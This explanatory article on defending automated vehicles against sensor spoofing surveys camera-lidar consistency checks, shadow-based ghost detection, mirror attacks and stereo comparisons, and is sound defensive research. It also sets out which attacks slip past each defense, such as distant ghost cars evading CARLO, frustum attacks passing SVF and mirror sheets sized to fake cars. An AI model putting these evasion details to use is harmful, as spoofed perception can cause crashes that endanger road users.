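# Cross-checking a vehicle's sensors to detect attacks on its perception

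## What does it mean to check one sensor against another?

An automated vehicle observes the road with several kinds of sensor, or modalities, mainly cameras, lidar and radar. Perception software turns their signals into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a size and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and the vehicle uses that list to plan its braking and steering. An attacker who corrupts the signals can therefore influence how the vehicle drives. Spoofing means sending false signals to a sensor so that it reports an object that is not there or misses a real one. Researchers have spoofed all three modalities.

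One defense is a consistency check, which compares two pieces of evidence about a detection and flags the detection if they contradict each other. For example, if the lidar detects a car 15 meters ahead but the camera image shows bare asphalt in the same place, at least one sensor is wrong, which is a reason to question the detection before braking. But two sensors can contradict each other only about something they both measure, and the three modalities overlap less than one might expect.

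### What each sensor measures

A camera records light on a flat grid of pixels, each representing one direction in space. Images carry the edges and colors that software needs to tell a cyclist from a mailbox. A single camera does not measure range, so a small car nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Software can estimate range from context, fairly well up close. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, tested three recent depth-estimation networks against long-range lidar. The network that did best at short range had an average error of 15% within 100 meters, 52% between 100 and 200 meters, and 78% beyond that. Two cameras a known distance apart estimate range much more accurately, though their accuracy also drops with distance. Darkness, glare and bad weather degrade any camera's images.

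Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance, the aim of the laser gives the direction, and each echo becomes a point in 3D. The points from one scan form a point cloud. The beams spread out from the sensor, so fewer of them hit an object when it is farther away. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, the paper behind a widely used driving dataset, counted at most 12,000 lidar points on an object at 3 meters and at most 100 at 80 meters. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, compared four roadside lidars and set 40 points as the minimum for useful data, since a target with fewer looked like a loose moving cluster of uncertain size, position and orientation. Pedestrians and cyclists fall below that minimum at shorter distances than cars because they have less surface for the beams to hit.

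With newer hardware, the problem begins farther from the vehicle. Schwarzkopf and colleagues used a vehicle whose seven lidars collect about 900,000 points per frame and reach 400 meters, compared with 35,000 points and 100 meters for the single lidar in nuScenes. Lidar still records no color, and fog or rain weakens its echoes.

Radar emits radio waves in short sweeps of rising or falling frequency. Herrmann, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels*, explain how an echo yields range, speed and angle. The sensor mixes the echo with the outgoing sweep, and the difference in frequency gives the range. The change in phase from one sweep to the next gives the speed, and the difference in phase between neighboring antennas gives the angle. Radar measures angle poorly because a sensor small enough for a car has little room for antennas. The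 automotive radar they mounted on a boat resolved about 6° horizontally and 35° vertically, while their better lidar resolved 0.1° to 0.4°. At 50 meters, 6° spans more than 5 meters, wider than a traffic lane. Interpolation can locate an isolated target to within about a degree, but two cars side by side may appear as one.

Radar's speed readings are also limited, because they capture only the part of the motion that points toward or away from the sensor. A car crossing at a right angle therefore shows a speed near zero. Newer "4D" radars also resolve height, but *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, a review by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), still lists sparse returns as a limitation, along with false returns from signals that bounce off several surfaces. Radar's main advantage is that darkness does not affect it and bad weather affects it less than the other two sensors.

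Camera and lidar readings can conflict on direction, outline and, more loosely, label, while lidar and radar readings can conflict on range. Cameras and ordinary pulsed lidars don't measure speed in a single frame, so software has to work it out from successive frames before comparing it with the radar reading.

### From a lidar point to a pixel

To compare a lidar point with an image, software has to work out which pixel the point should land on. The calculation has two steps, which *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) writes out in the standard form. The first step converts the point from the lidar's coordinates to the camera's with a rotation and a shift, because the two sensors sit in different places and face slightly different ways. Engineers call that rotation and shift the extrinsic calibration. The second step divides by depth:

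u = f · X / Z + c_x  
v = f · Y / Z + c_y

Here X, Y and Z are the point's distances to the right of, below and in front of the camera. The focal length f (in pixels, assumed equal in both directions) and the image center (c_x, c_y) are part of the camera's intrinsic calibration.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image center at (800, 450), a lidar point 2 meters to the right, half a meter down and 20 meters ahead lands on pixel (900, 475). So does a point 4 meters to the right, 1 meter down and 40 meters ahead. The image doesn't record depth, so a pixel can't be converted back to a point without supplying one. A box in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance, and a lidar object anywhere inside it can be consistent with the box.

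An accurate projection requires an accurate calibration. If the lidar sits 1 centimeter from where the software assumes, every point is off by 1 centimeter, regardless of distance. The displacement from a rotation error grows with distance, so an error of 1° shifts a point by 17 centimeters at 10 meters and 1.7 meters at 100 meters. For this reason, *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (2025) warns about rotation errors for distant objects in particular. Schwarzkopf and colleagues calibrated their sensors to 1 centimeter and 0.1°, which keeps the rotation error under 20 centimeters at 100 meters. A calibration can also drift after the vehicle leaves the workshop. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) treats detecting this drift on the road as a separate problem, and creates its test cases by adding small rotations and shifts to the calibration of the KITTI driving dataset.

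The comparison also has to account for when each sensor took its measurement. A camera exposes its image almost instantly, while a lidar spinning 20 times per second takes 50 milliseconds to complete a sweep. In that time, a car approaching at 20 meters per second moves one meter. The nuScenes vehicles reduce the mismatch by triggering each camera just as the lidar sweeps across the middle of that camera's view.

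Even a perfect fit between the two sensors is only limited evidence that they are accurate. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (2026) concerns lidars with errors in their vertical beam angles. The extrinsic calibration can absorb these errors, so that the lidar's points line up with the image even though its measurements are wrong.

### What an attacker wants

Attackers have three aims. The first is to create a ghost object, which perception reports although nothing is there. For example, an attacker at the roadside can fire timed laser pulses into a passing vehicle's lidar so that a car-shaped cluster of points appears in an empty lane and the vehicle brakes hard in moving traffic. The second is to hide a real object. False pulses can mask the echoes from a pedestrian, so that perception drops the pedestrian and the vehicle drives on. The third is to make perception get something wrong about a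 real object that it still detects. Stickers on a stop sign can make the camera software label it as a speed limit sign, or a projected pattern can shift the camera's box around a parked car until the car seems to be pulling out.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025; short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security) sorts the published sensor attacks on cars, drones and ground robots into 34 types and traces each to its likely outcome. False objects mostly lead to needless braking, hidden objects to collisions, and misread signs to broken traffic rules. The same device can sometimes carry out several kinds of attack. For example, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes MadRadar, which estimates an unknown radar's settings by listening to its signal and can then make the radar detect a false object, miss a real one or report one in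 the wrong place. Spoofing hardware has also become more capable.

Defenders have to check for ghosts and hidden objects differently. A ghost appears as a detection, which software can test. The attacked sensor doesn't detect a hidden object at all, so a check can find the object only by starting from other evidence that it should be there.

### The check as a statistical test

A consistency check turns the comparison into a score and tests that score against a threshold. For camera and lidar, an obvious score is the overlap between their boxes. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, gives the usual rule for pairing detections from the two sensors. Software projects the lidar's 3D box into the image, then divides the area it shares with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. The ratio runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical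 ones. If it exceeds a threshold, the software treats the boxes as one object. A consistency check can use the same ratio and raise an alarm when a lidar box has no camera box that overlaps it by more than the threshold.

The calibration error from before shows why the threshold is hard to set. If a rotation error of 1° shifts the lidar box of a 1.8-meter-wide car sideways, the overlap is still 0.82 at 10 meters. At 100 meters it is about 0.02, and the check flags a real car. Miscalibration is one of many causes of benign disagreement, meaning a contradiction between sensors that no attacker caused.

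Two rates describe how well a check performs. The true positive rate is the share of attacked cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unattacked cases that it flags. Demanding more overlap raises both rates, so changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both kinds at once requires a score that better separates attacked from unattacked data. According to Zhang and colleagues, any such defense depends on the errors that an attack causes being separable from benign variability.

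A true or false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts, such as objects or frames. The annotated frames in nuScenes contain on average 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles. If its errors were independent, a check with a false positive rate of 1% per object would raise at least one false alarm in 24% of frames with that many objects. False alarms can also far outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. Suppose an attack affects one detection in a million, and a check has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, both per object. For every attacked object it flags, it also flags about a thousand that were not attacked.

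The true positive rate also depends on which attacks the check faces, and the attacker chooses those. Naive spoofing targets one sensor without regard to what the others report, and checks tend to score well against it. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to pass it, so a rate measured against naive spoofing does not apply to adaptive attacks.

### How checking differs from fusion

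Most automated vehicles already combine their sensors through fusion, which merges evidence to find objects. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting the point cloud into the image before detecting anything. Late fusion merges the detections produced separately from each sensor's data, often with the overlap rule above.

Fusion offers some protection. If an attacker erases a car from the lidar data, the camera may still detect it. Few attack studies have measured how much this helps. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, only 4 were tested against a system with fusion.

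But fusion outputs a list of objects that doesn't show where the sensors disagreed. When the fusion software gives lidar more weight than the camera, a false object from the lidar can go onto the list with no sign that the camera image showed an empty road. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) notes the same gap for ordinary faults, where fusion masks a degraded sensor without identifying it. A consistency check instead outputs the disagreement, to test whether the sensor data can be trusted at all.

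A check between two sensors cannot by itself show which one is wrong. A lidar box with no matching camera box may be a ghost in the lidar data, or it may just as well be a real car that an attacker has hidden from the camera. The mismatch is the same in both cases, but the vehicle should ignore the object in the first and brake in the second.

### Three places to look for a contradiction

Partly for that reason, designers check whether a single sensor's data obeys physics, as well as comparing sensors. A real car blocks laser pulses, so the region behind it, its lidar shadow, should hold almost no points. Designers also check how detections change over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), for example, compares the objects that lidar perception detects with the objects expected from their motion.

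Only the comparison between sensors is cross-modal, since the physics and time checks can both run on one lidar. Those checks are a useful addition because a second sensor often can't help. At night the camera image may be too dark to confirm anything, and at long range a pedestrian may return too few lidar points to contradict the camera. An attacker may also have compromised both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates an attack in which the camera and lidar both detect the same nonexistent object.

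Zhang and colleagues observe that many attacks lack either precision or continuity, so the false object is slightly out of place or does not last. Each kind of check catches a different error. A spoofed car whose lidar points exactly fill a bounding box from the camera may still flicker from one frame to the next, or the lidar may detect road surface behind it, where a solid car would have blocked the laser.

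## Can the space behind an object show that a lidar detection is fake?

A solid car stops nearly every laser pulse that hits it, so the lidar should receive few echoes from inside it or from the road behind it. An attacker can fake a car by using a laser to add false echoes, but all the lidar's other pulses still pass through the empty space and return from whatever lies beyond. Echoes from behind a detected object are therefore evidence that the object is fake.

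Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, built a check on this principle after working out why fake objects fool lidar perception. In the KITTI dataset, a real car 5 to 8 meters ahead returns about 2,000 points, but earlier attackers had made Apollo, Baidu's driving software, detect a car at that distance from only 60. Real cars can return that few points when they are far away or partly hidden by another object. Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars, moved them to 5 to 8 meters in front of the vehicle with nothing in between, and ran three detectors on them. The detectors still found every car, with almost the same confidence as before. Moving the points of 100 cars from more than 30 meters away gave the same result. The detectors had learned what a partly visible car looks like, but not that something has to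 be blocking the view. With more than 60 such points, an attacker could fool all three detectors over 80% of the time.

Newer detectors have the same weakness. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulated ghost cars of 100 to 1,000 points, mostly 15 to 20 meters ahead, and tested nine detectors on them. The most vulnerable detector accepted 54% of the densest ghosts that stayed fixed to one spot on the road. Detectors that did better on clean data tended to be easier to fool. The researchers suspect this is because of a common training shortcut, in which developers create more examples by copying cars from one scene into another, often without considering what the pasted car would block or what would block it. Training on these scenes rewards a detector for accepting cars even when the pattern of blocked and visible objects is physically impossible.

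### CARLO: counting the pulses that pass through

Sun and colleagues' check, CARLO, tests each box that a detector outputs, so it works with existing lidar detectors without retraining them. It uses two ratios, one for a thorough check and one for a fast check.

The thorough one is the free-space ratio. Software divides the space around the box into cubes 25 centimeters wide and initially marks them all as occupied. It then follows each laser pulse from the lidar to the point that returned the echo, and marks every cube along the way as free, since a pulse can't cross a solid object. The ratio is

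f = free cubes in the box / all cubes in the box

In a real car the pulses end at the near surface, so most cubes deeper in the box keep their original mark. In a ghost, pulses cross the box from front to back and clear much of it. Sun and colleagues computed f for real cars in the KITTI training data and for 600 simulated ghosts. The two ranges did not overlap, even after they allowed for errors in the detector's boxes. But the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per car, roughly as long as running the detector.

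The laser-penetration ratio avoids the tracing and only counts points. The pulses aimed at a box fill a frustum, here with the lidar rather than the camera at its tip. The box divides the frustum into a part in front, a part inside and a part behind:

g = points behind the box / all points in the frustum

Suppose 2,000 of the pulses aimed at a box 6 meters away return an echo. If the car is real, perhaps 1,900 echoes come from the car, 40 from the road in front of it and 60 from behind it, through the windows. Then g is 60/2,000, or 0.03. If the car is fake and consists of 100 spoofed points, no car blocks the other 1,900 pulses. Perhaps 200 of them hit the road in front of the box or under it, and 1,700 hit something behind it. Then g is 1,700/2,000, or 0.85.

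Computing g takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card, but g is less reliable than f because a slightly misplaced box puts ground points on the wrong side of its boundary. With realistic box errors, the range of g for real cars overlapped the range for ghosts. CARLO therefore uses g only for the clear cases. It accepts a detection if g is lower than in any ghost and rejects it if g is higher than in any real car, with a small margin on both sides. Otherwise, it computes f and compares it with a threshold halfway between the ranges for real cars and ghosts. The two stages together take 8.5 milliseconds per car on average.

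Sun and colleagues tested CARLO by placing ghosts 5 to 8 meters ahead of the vehicle in KITTI scenes. The ghosts had up to 200 points, the most their spoofing hardware could inject reliably. At 200 points, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time without CARLO and less than 9.5% with it. Across all ghost sizes, CARLO cut the mean attack success rate to about 5.5%. The remaining ghosts got through because the detector drew badly fitting boxes around them.

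At least 99.5% of the detections CARLO flagged were ghosts, and the real cars it flagged were all 40 meters or more away. But Sun and colleagues put ghosts in every scene. Attacks are rare on real roads, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flagged detections there.

Sun and colleagues also tested CARLO against an adaptive attacker, who tried to make the detector draw a smaller box with less free space inside. CARLO withstood the attack, but the test was fairly mild because the attacker could only shift and rotate the ghost's points as a group, which barely changes the size of the box. The researchers concede that if an attacker could inject about 1,500 points, no software could tell the result from a real car, and that the vehicle should then brake.

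Their second defense, sequential view fusion (SVF), builds occlusion information into the detector. It first projects the lidar points onto a flat image from the lidar's viewpoint, where a hidden car and the object hiding it appear side by side. A neural network uses this image to estimate how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and a conventional 3D detector then uses those estimates along with the points. SVF reduced the mean attack success rate further, to about 2.3%. However, SVF requires retraining the detector and makes it slightly less accurate. For PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, average precision (a standard accuracy score) on moderately difficult cars fell from 76.9% to 74.1%.

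### Shadow-Catcher: examining the ground behind the object

CARLO works poorly on pedestrians. Their boxes are only a few cubes wide, and *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) found that the free-space ratio was mostly zero for both full pedestrian point clouds and copies thinned to 60 points. The laser-penetration ratios of real and spoofed pedestrians overlapped too. Pedestrians are also easier to fake because they average 206 points in KITTI, about as many as the attacker can inject.

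Shadow-Catcher examines an object's lidar shadow, the gap in ground echoes behind it, which is visible even for small objects. An initial manual check of 120 KITTI scenes found shadows behind 597 of 607 real objects. The exceptions included people standing directly in front of a vehicle, because their shadows couldn't be separated from the vehicle.

The software starts by predicting where the shadow should be. Lines from the lidar past the outermost corners of the detected box form its sides. Its length follows from the pulse that just clears the top of the object. Over the distance d to the far side of the object, that pulse drops from the height of the lidar, H, to the height of the object, h. It keeps dropping at the same rate until it reaches the road, so by similar triangles the length of the shadow is

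l = d · h / (H − h)

With the lidar 1.73 meters above the road, a child 1 meter tall whose far side is 8 meters away casts a shadow 11 meters long. A car 1.5 meters tall at the same distance casts a 52-meter shadow. An object that reaches the lidar's height casts a shadow that extends beyond the lidar's range. Shadow-Catcher examines only the first 20 centimeters above the ground. This height worked best in the paper's tests because a taller region picks up branches and signs.

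Real shadows are rarely perfectly empty, so the software gives each point inside a weight according to its position:

w_start = 0.5^(s/α)  
w_mid = 0.5^(m/α)

Here s runs from 0 next to the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, and m runs from 0 on the center line to 1 at the edge. α controls how fast the weights fall. The anomaly score is the average of w_start × w_mid over all points in the shadow, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, with α = 0.5, a shadow containing a single point at s = 0.25 and m = 0.25 scores 0.47. If the point is instead at s = 0.8 and m = 0.8, the score is 0.05. Shadow-Catcher treats a shadow as anomalous if its score exceeds 0.2.

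A real object can also have an anomalous shadow, because an attacker could inject points behind it to make the vehicle reject it. This is called an invalidation attack. Shadow-Catcher therefore groups the points in an anomalous shadow into clusters and passes the number of clusters and their average size to a classifier. Ground echoes behind a ghost usually form clusters, while 86% of real shadows contained no clusters. The classifier told the two kinds of shadow apart with 96% accuracy.

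Hau and colleagues tested the check on 600 KITTI scenes, each with a ghost car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 meters ahead. Its accuracy was 0.94, with a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.069, both per object. The ghosts it missed mostly stood where the lidar had recorded no ground. The real objects it flagged had larger objects behind them, whose echoes fell inside the predicted shadow. A false positive rate of 0.069 is high for a vehicle that checks every object in every frame. The 120 hand-labeled scenes contain about five objects each, so if errors are independent, the check would flag at least one real object in roughly 30% of such scenes. The classifier could correct some of these errors.

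The authors also limit the check to objects within 10 meters. A spoofed point replaces the echo that the same pulse would otherwise have returned from the ground, so a dense enough ghost produces its own shadow. How many points that takes depends on distance, as the authors' averages for KITTI show:

| Distance (m) | Ground points in a 2 m × 2 m patch | Points per car | Points per pedestrian | Points per cyclist |
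|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,295 | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,718 |
| 5–10 | 859 | 2,040 | 455 | 651 |
| 10–15 | 288 | 865 | 207 | 263 |
| 15–20 | 196 | 405 | 99 | 125 |
| 20–25 | 103 | 208 | 62 | 78 |
| 25–30 | 73 | 117 | 42 | 53 |

With 200 spoofed points, an attacker can reproduce an entire pedestrian at distances of about 10 meters or more and an entire car at about 20 meters or more. These minimum distances are longer for a lidar with more beams and shorter for a stronger spoofer.

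### Why the checks did worse when another team rebuilt them

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher independently. They could not find the source code for any of them, so they wrote their own versions.

For ghosts 5 to 8 meters ahead, CARLO and SVF performed about as well as Sun and colleagues had reported. But when Hallyburton and colleagues moved a 200-point ghost to 30 meters, CARLO did little better than guessing, because the frustum of a distant box holds so few echoes that an attacker can replace most of them. If the box in the earlier example were five times as far away, it would cover about one twenty-fifth as much of the lidar's view, and its frustum would hold about 80 echoes instead of 2,000. If an attacker replaced 72 of them, at most 8 could come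 from behind the box. That would make g at most 0.1, much closer to the real car's 0.03 than to the nearby ghost's 0.85.

So the two results are compatible, and they differ because the teams placed their ghosts at different distances. The limitation matters because an attacker can start a ghost at 40 meters and move it toward the vehicle, which may brake or swerve before the ghost is close enough for CARLO to catch it. The simulated attackers in *ATLAS* have even more points. Their densest ghosts have 500 to 1,000 points at 15 to 20 meters, where an average car in KITTI has 405, although *ATLAS* uses data from a different lidar.

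SVF let through 90.3% of frustum attacks, in which the attacker places the ghost in line with a real object.

Shadow-Catcher did much worse than in the original tests when Hallyburton and colleagues ran it on the bounding boxes from several detectors. With five of those detectors, it rejected between 64% and 97% of the real objects, so a vehicle that acted on those results would ignore most of the traffic around it.

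They give several reasons for the gap. Hau and colleagues had chosen their settings on the same scenes they used to measure performance, and had tried only a few different ghosts. They had also taken the boxes around objects from KITTI's human labels instead of from a detector. The formula for the shadow's length shows how much this can matter. If a car is 1.4 meters tall and its far side is 8 meters away, its shadow is 34 meters long. If the detector's box is 10 centimeters too tall, the software calculates a 52-meter shadow and searches an extra 18 meters of ordinary road. Errors in width also grow with distance. A box edge that is 30 centimeters off at 8 meters moves the edge of the shadow by more than a meter at 30 meters. The scoring makes these errors worse because the score is an average over the points present, so a few ground echoes in an otherwise empty shadow can determine it.

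Differences between the two versions of the software may also explain some of the gap. Still, the original false positive rate of 0.069 was measured using human labels, which a vehicle on the road will never have. The evidence for CARLO is stronger in this respect because Sun and colleagues tested it on boxes that detectors had produced.

### Finding hidden objects by their shadows

Shadow-Catcher starts from a detected box, so it can't find an object that an attacker has hidden from the detector. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) reversed the procedure in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, using shadows to look for the objects that cast them. This can work because in many object-hiding attacks, the object still blocks laser pulses and casts a shadow even though the detector misses it.

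Their software searches an area 10 meters wide and 30 meters long in front of the vehicle. It divides a thin layer at ground level into cells 30 centimeters wide and groups neighboring empty cells into shadows. From each empty cell, it searches back toward the lidar and collects the points along the way, because something there must have blocked the pulses. It discards the points from objects the detector has already found. Any remaining clusters of points are obstacles the detector missed.

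In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the search area contained 10,426 labeled objects, and the method traced shadows back to 98.4% of them. Most of the others were so close to the edge of the area that their shadows fell outside it. The estimated distance to the near side of an object was off by 1.8 meters on average. That is precise enough to determine roughly where the vehicle should stop, though the method can't identify the obstacle.

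The method's reported false positive rate is 11.9%, counting detected obstacles that matched no labeled object. Many of these were road dividers and traffic lights, which are real obstacles that block laser pulses but which KITTI doesn't label. A vehicle that used the method to detect attacks would therefore need another way to tell a traffic light from a hidden pedestrian, such as a map of fixed structures. It would also need much faster software, because the prototype took 36.5 seconds per scene.

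Hau and colleagues only simulated hiding attacks, by deleting objects from the list of detections and leaving the point cloud unchanged, so the 98.4% applies only to attacks that leave the shadow intact. An adaptive attacker could fill the shadow with injected points, a case Hau and colleagues left for later work. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) adds that the search can also miss an object hidden in a way that leaves no shadow.

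Attacks can also erase a real object's own points. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a roadside spoofer that removes all the points in a wedge of the lidar's view. In one test, a pedestrian walking in front of a stopped vehicle disappeared from the point cloud. After such an attack, the ground behind the pedestrian still has no points, but a search from there back toward the lidar finds none to group into an obstacle. The paper therefore proposes treating a large empty region as suspicious if no detected object explains it.

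### Shadows without objects

However, an empty region does not prove that an obstacle is present, because some materials return no echo. A mirror lying flat on the road reflects laser pulses away from the vehicle, so the lidar records a gap in the ground. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible but Detected* that such a gap can make a detector report a car, an attack they call Shadow Hack.

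The cause is the training data. KITTI's annotators looked at camera images as well as point clouds, and labeled cars that the lidar had barely measured. Of the 28,242 cars in the dataset, 332 have no lidar points and about a tenth have 10 or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to treat a car-shaped gap as a car.

Kobayashi and colleagues used simulation to find the most effective shape, a strip 5 meters long and about 1.5 meters wide. They then laid a mirror sheet of that size on a real road and recorded 50 lidar frames from each of five distances. PointPillars detected a nonexistent car in every frame at 10 meters and in 98% of frames at 15 meters, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 meters. SECOND-IoU, a similar detector, made the same error in 98% of frames at 10 meters and rarely or never at the other distances. The attack depends on how far apart the lidar's beams hit the ground,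 so the range at which it works varies with the lidar model. Dirt, bending and rain make the mirror less effective.

The attack also works only on certain detectors. It never fooled PointRCNN in simulation, which the authors think is because PointRCNN classifies individual points instead of the contents of grid cells. It also failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft data, whose annotators label only objects with lidar points. When the authors relabeled KITTI similarly, the attack became much less effective. Developers could therefore remove most of the weakness by changing the training labels, but labels for fully hidden cars help a vehicle keep track of cars that briefly disappear from view.

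The BBValidator defense requires a detected object to contain lidar points. It raises the bottom of the detected box slightly to exclude the road surface, counts the points left inside, and discards the detection if there are too few. In 111 frames where Shadow Hack had worked, raising the bottom by 5 centimeters and requiring at least 8 points removed every fake object. BBValidator had little effect on normal detection. Across all tested settings, PointPillars' average precision on KITTI cars never fell more than 0.0004 below its baseline of 77.2881, and it usually rose slightly because BBValidator also removed some ordinary errors.

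Higher point thresholds sometimes made the lidar software discard real cars in a test that combined lidar with a camera, a drawback not reflected in this average. The vehicle kept those cars on its list only because the camera had detected them too. BBValidator also doesn't stop the ghosts that CARLO targets, since 60 spoofed points easily pass a minimum of 8. An attacker might even get a mirror ghost past it by placing a small object on the sheet, if the detector still reported a car.

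## Can comparing camera and lidar expose a ghost obstacle or a projected image?

A laser that adds false points to a lidar scan does not affect the camera, so when the lidar detects a ghost car, the camera still records an empty road. If an attacker instead projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera records a person while the lidar measures flat ground. Each attack deceives only one sensor, so software can look for a mismatch between the two.

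### Matching boxes

The basic check pairs lidar boxes with camera boxes by the overlap ratio introduced earlier, using each box only once. It rejects a pair if the overlap is too small or the labels are incompatible, such as "car" and "pedestrian". It then flags every unpaired box that lies where both sensors have a clear view.

Suppose an attacker creates a ghost car 15 meters ahead, 1.8 meters wide and 1.5 meters tall. The camera is 1.5 meters above the road and has the same focal length (1,000 pixels) and image center (800, 450) as in the earlier example. The near side of the ghost projects onto columns 740 to 860 and rows 450 to 550, where the image shows only asphalt. The nearest real car is at the same distance but 3.5 meters to the left, and it fills columns 507 to 627. The two boxes don't touch, so the ghost's best overlap is 0 and the check flags it at any threshold.

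The check does not depend on how the attacker produced the points, so it is useful against mirrors, which can create ghosts from real echoes. A pulse bounces off the mirror, hits another object and returns by the same path. The lidar software calculates positions as if the pulse had traveled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) note in *MirrorGuard* that existing spoofing defenses fail against these ghosts because every point is a genuine distance measurement. In their simulation, a vehicle stopped for a mirror ghost and the car behind crashed into it.

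*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), another study of mirror attacks, proposes comparing lidar with a camera or radar and flagging any lidar object that has no counterpart in the image. But a mirror also reflects visible light, so from some angles the camera may record the same reflected car in the same direction. MirrorGuard avoids this by using only lidar. It looks for a group of points whose directions all pass through one small surface and whose echoes are weakened by two reflections, with no direct echoes from beyond that surface. On recordings of real mirror attacks, it removed 96.31% of the ghost points and kept 99.99% of the other points.

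Darkness is a more common problem for box matching. *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that at night a camera may miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, and that a simple check would then discard the obstacle as a ghost. The paper suggests adding a thermal camera, which would record only the background temperature at the location of a ghost. This should work well for pedestrians, who are usually warmer than the road, but less well for a parked car that has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings.

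### What fusion does without a separate check

Some fusion software already rejects most objects that appear only in the lidar data. Hallyburton and colleagues measured this by injecting 10 to 200 lidar points into KITTI scenes, in the pattern of partly hidden cars and without regard to the camera image. This naive spoofing generally succeeded in less than 5% of attempts against three camera-lidar detectors, Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, none of which had a dedicated defense.

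The two Frustum detectors resist ghosts because they run a camera detector first and then search for 3D objects only inside the frustums of that detector's boxes. A ghost in an empty lane lies outside every frustum, so the software never examines its points. AVOD uses a neural network to combine features from the image and the point cloud. It has no fixed rule that the camera must confirm an object, but it also rejected most of the ghosts.

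EPNet, which also combines features, was much easier to fool. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its high rate of false detections even without an attack. On KITTI data, nearly 40% of its detections were false, and it made 2.2 times as many false detections as AVOD. So adding a camera to a lidar detector doesn't guarantee protection, even against an attacker who ignores the camera. Protection depends on how much evidence the trained network requires before it reports an object.

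The Frustum detectors need a camera box for every object, which protects them but also means they can't detect a pedestrian the camera missed in the dark, however many lidar points the pedestrian returns.

Other fusion systems put more weight on lidar. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety because the fusion software relied so strongly on the lidar's 3D data. The same reliance made attacks on the lidar especially harmful. The paper proposes monitoring the two sensors for an imbalance in their data and fusing tracks built separately from each sensor. This approach significantly reduced the attack success rate.

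The 5% figure applies only to naive spoofing. Hallyburton and colleagues fooled all of these detectors by placing the false points inside the frustum of a real car.

### Comparing distances instead of boxes

Box matching with a single camera compares direction and outline but not distance. A pair of cameras can supply the distance. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in their two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. This shift, called disparity, is

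d = f · B / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the object. With f = 1,000 and cameras half a meter apart, an object 15 meters away shifts by 33 pixels and one 30 meters away by 17.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposed a way to detect attacks on cameras and lidar and identify the attacked sensor. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes the comparison for one lidar and two cameras. Software computes a disparity map from the two camera images, then makes a second map by projecting the lidar points into one of the images and converting their distances into disparities. The score is the share of validly compared pixels at which the two maps disagree.

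In the ghost car example, a false point halfway up the car lands on row 500. The lidar puts it 15 meters away, but in that direction the cameras record a patch of road 30 meters away. The disparities for those two distances differ by about 17 pixels, which would be a large error for stereo software on a clear image. The comparison doesn't require a detector to recognize anything, so it also covers objects that neither detector was trained to label, such as a fallen tree. It could also expose a ghost placed in line with a real car, even though box matching might pair the two.

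The comparison becomes less sensitive with distance. If a ghost is 60 meters away and the nearest real surface behind it is a wall at 80 meters, their disparities are 8.3 and 6.3 pixels. A two-pixel matching error would hide the difference. Such errors are more likely on smooth asphalt or in the dark, where the images contain little detail to match.

A score for the whole image can also barely register a small attack. If 20,000 pixels have both a lidar and a stereo value, 200 spoofed points change the share of disagreeing pixels by at most one percentage point. A bright light that blinds one camera would change it far more. Software would be better at finding a single ghost obstacle if it calculated the share inside the box around each detected object.

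Identifying the attacked sensor takes more than one comparison. Suppose a vehicle has cameras A, B and C. If the lidar's distances match those computed from B and C, but not those from A and B or from A and C, camera A is probably the one being attacked. With only one pair of cameras, a mismatch could come from either camera or from the lidar.

### LIFE: three comparisons in one system

Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, combined several of these ideas in a system called LIFE. It uses lidar and stereo cameras to check for sensor faults and miscalibration as well as attacks.

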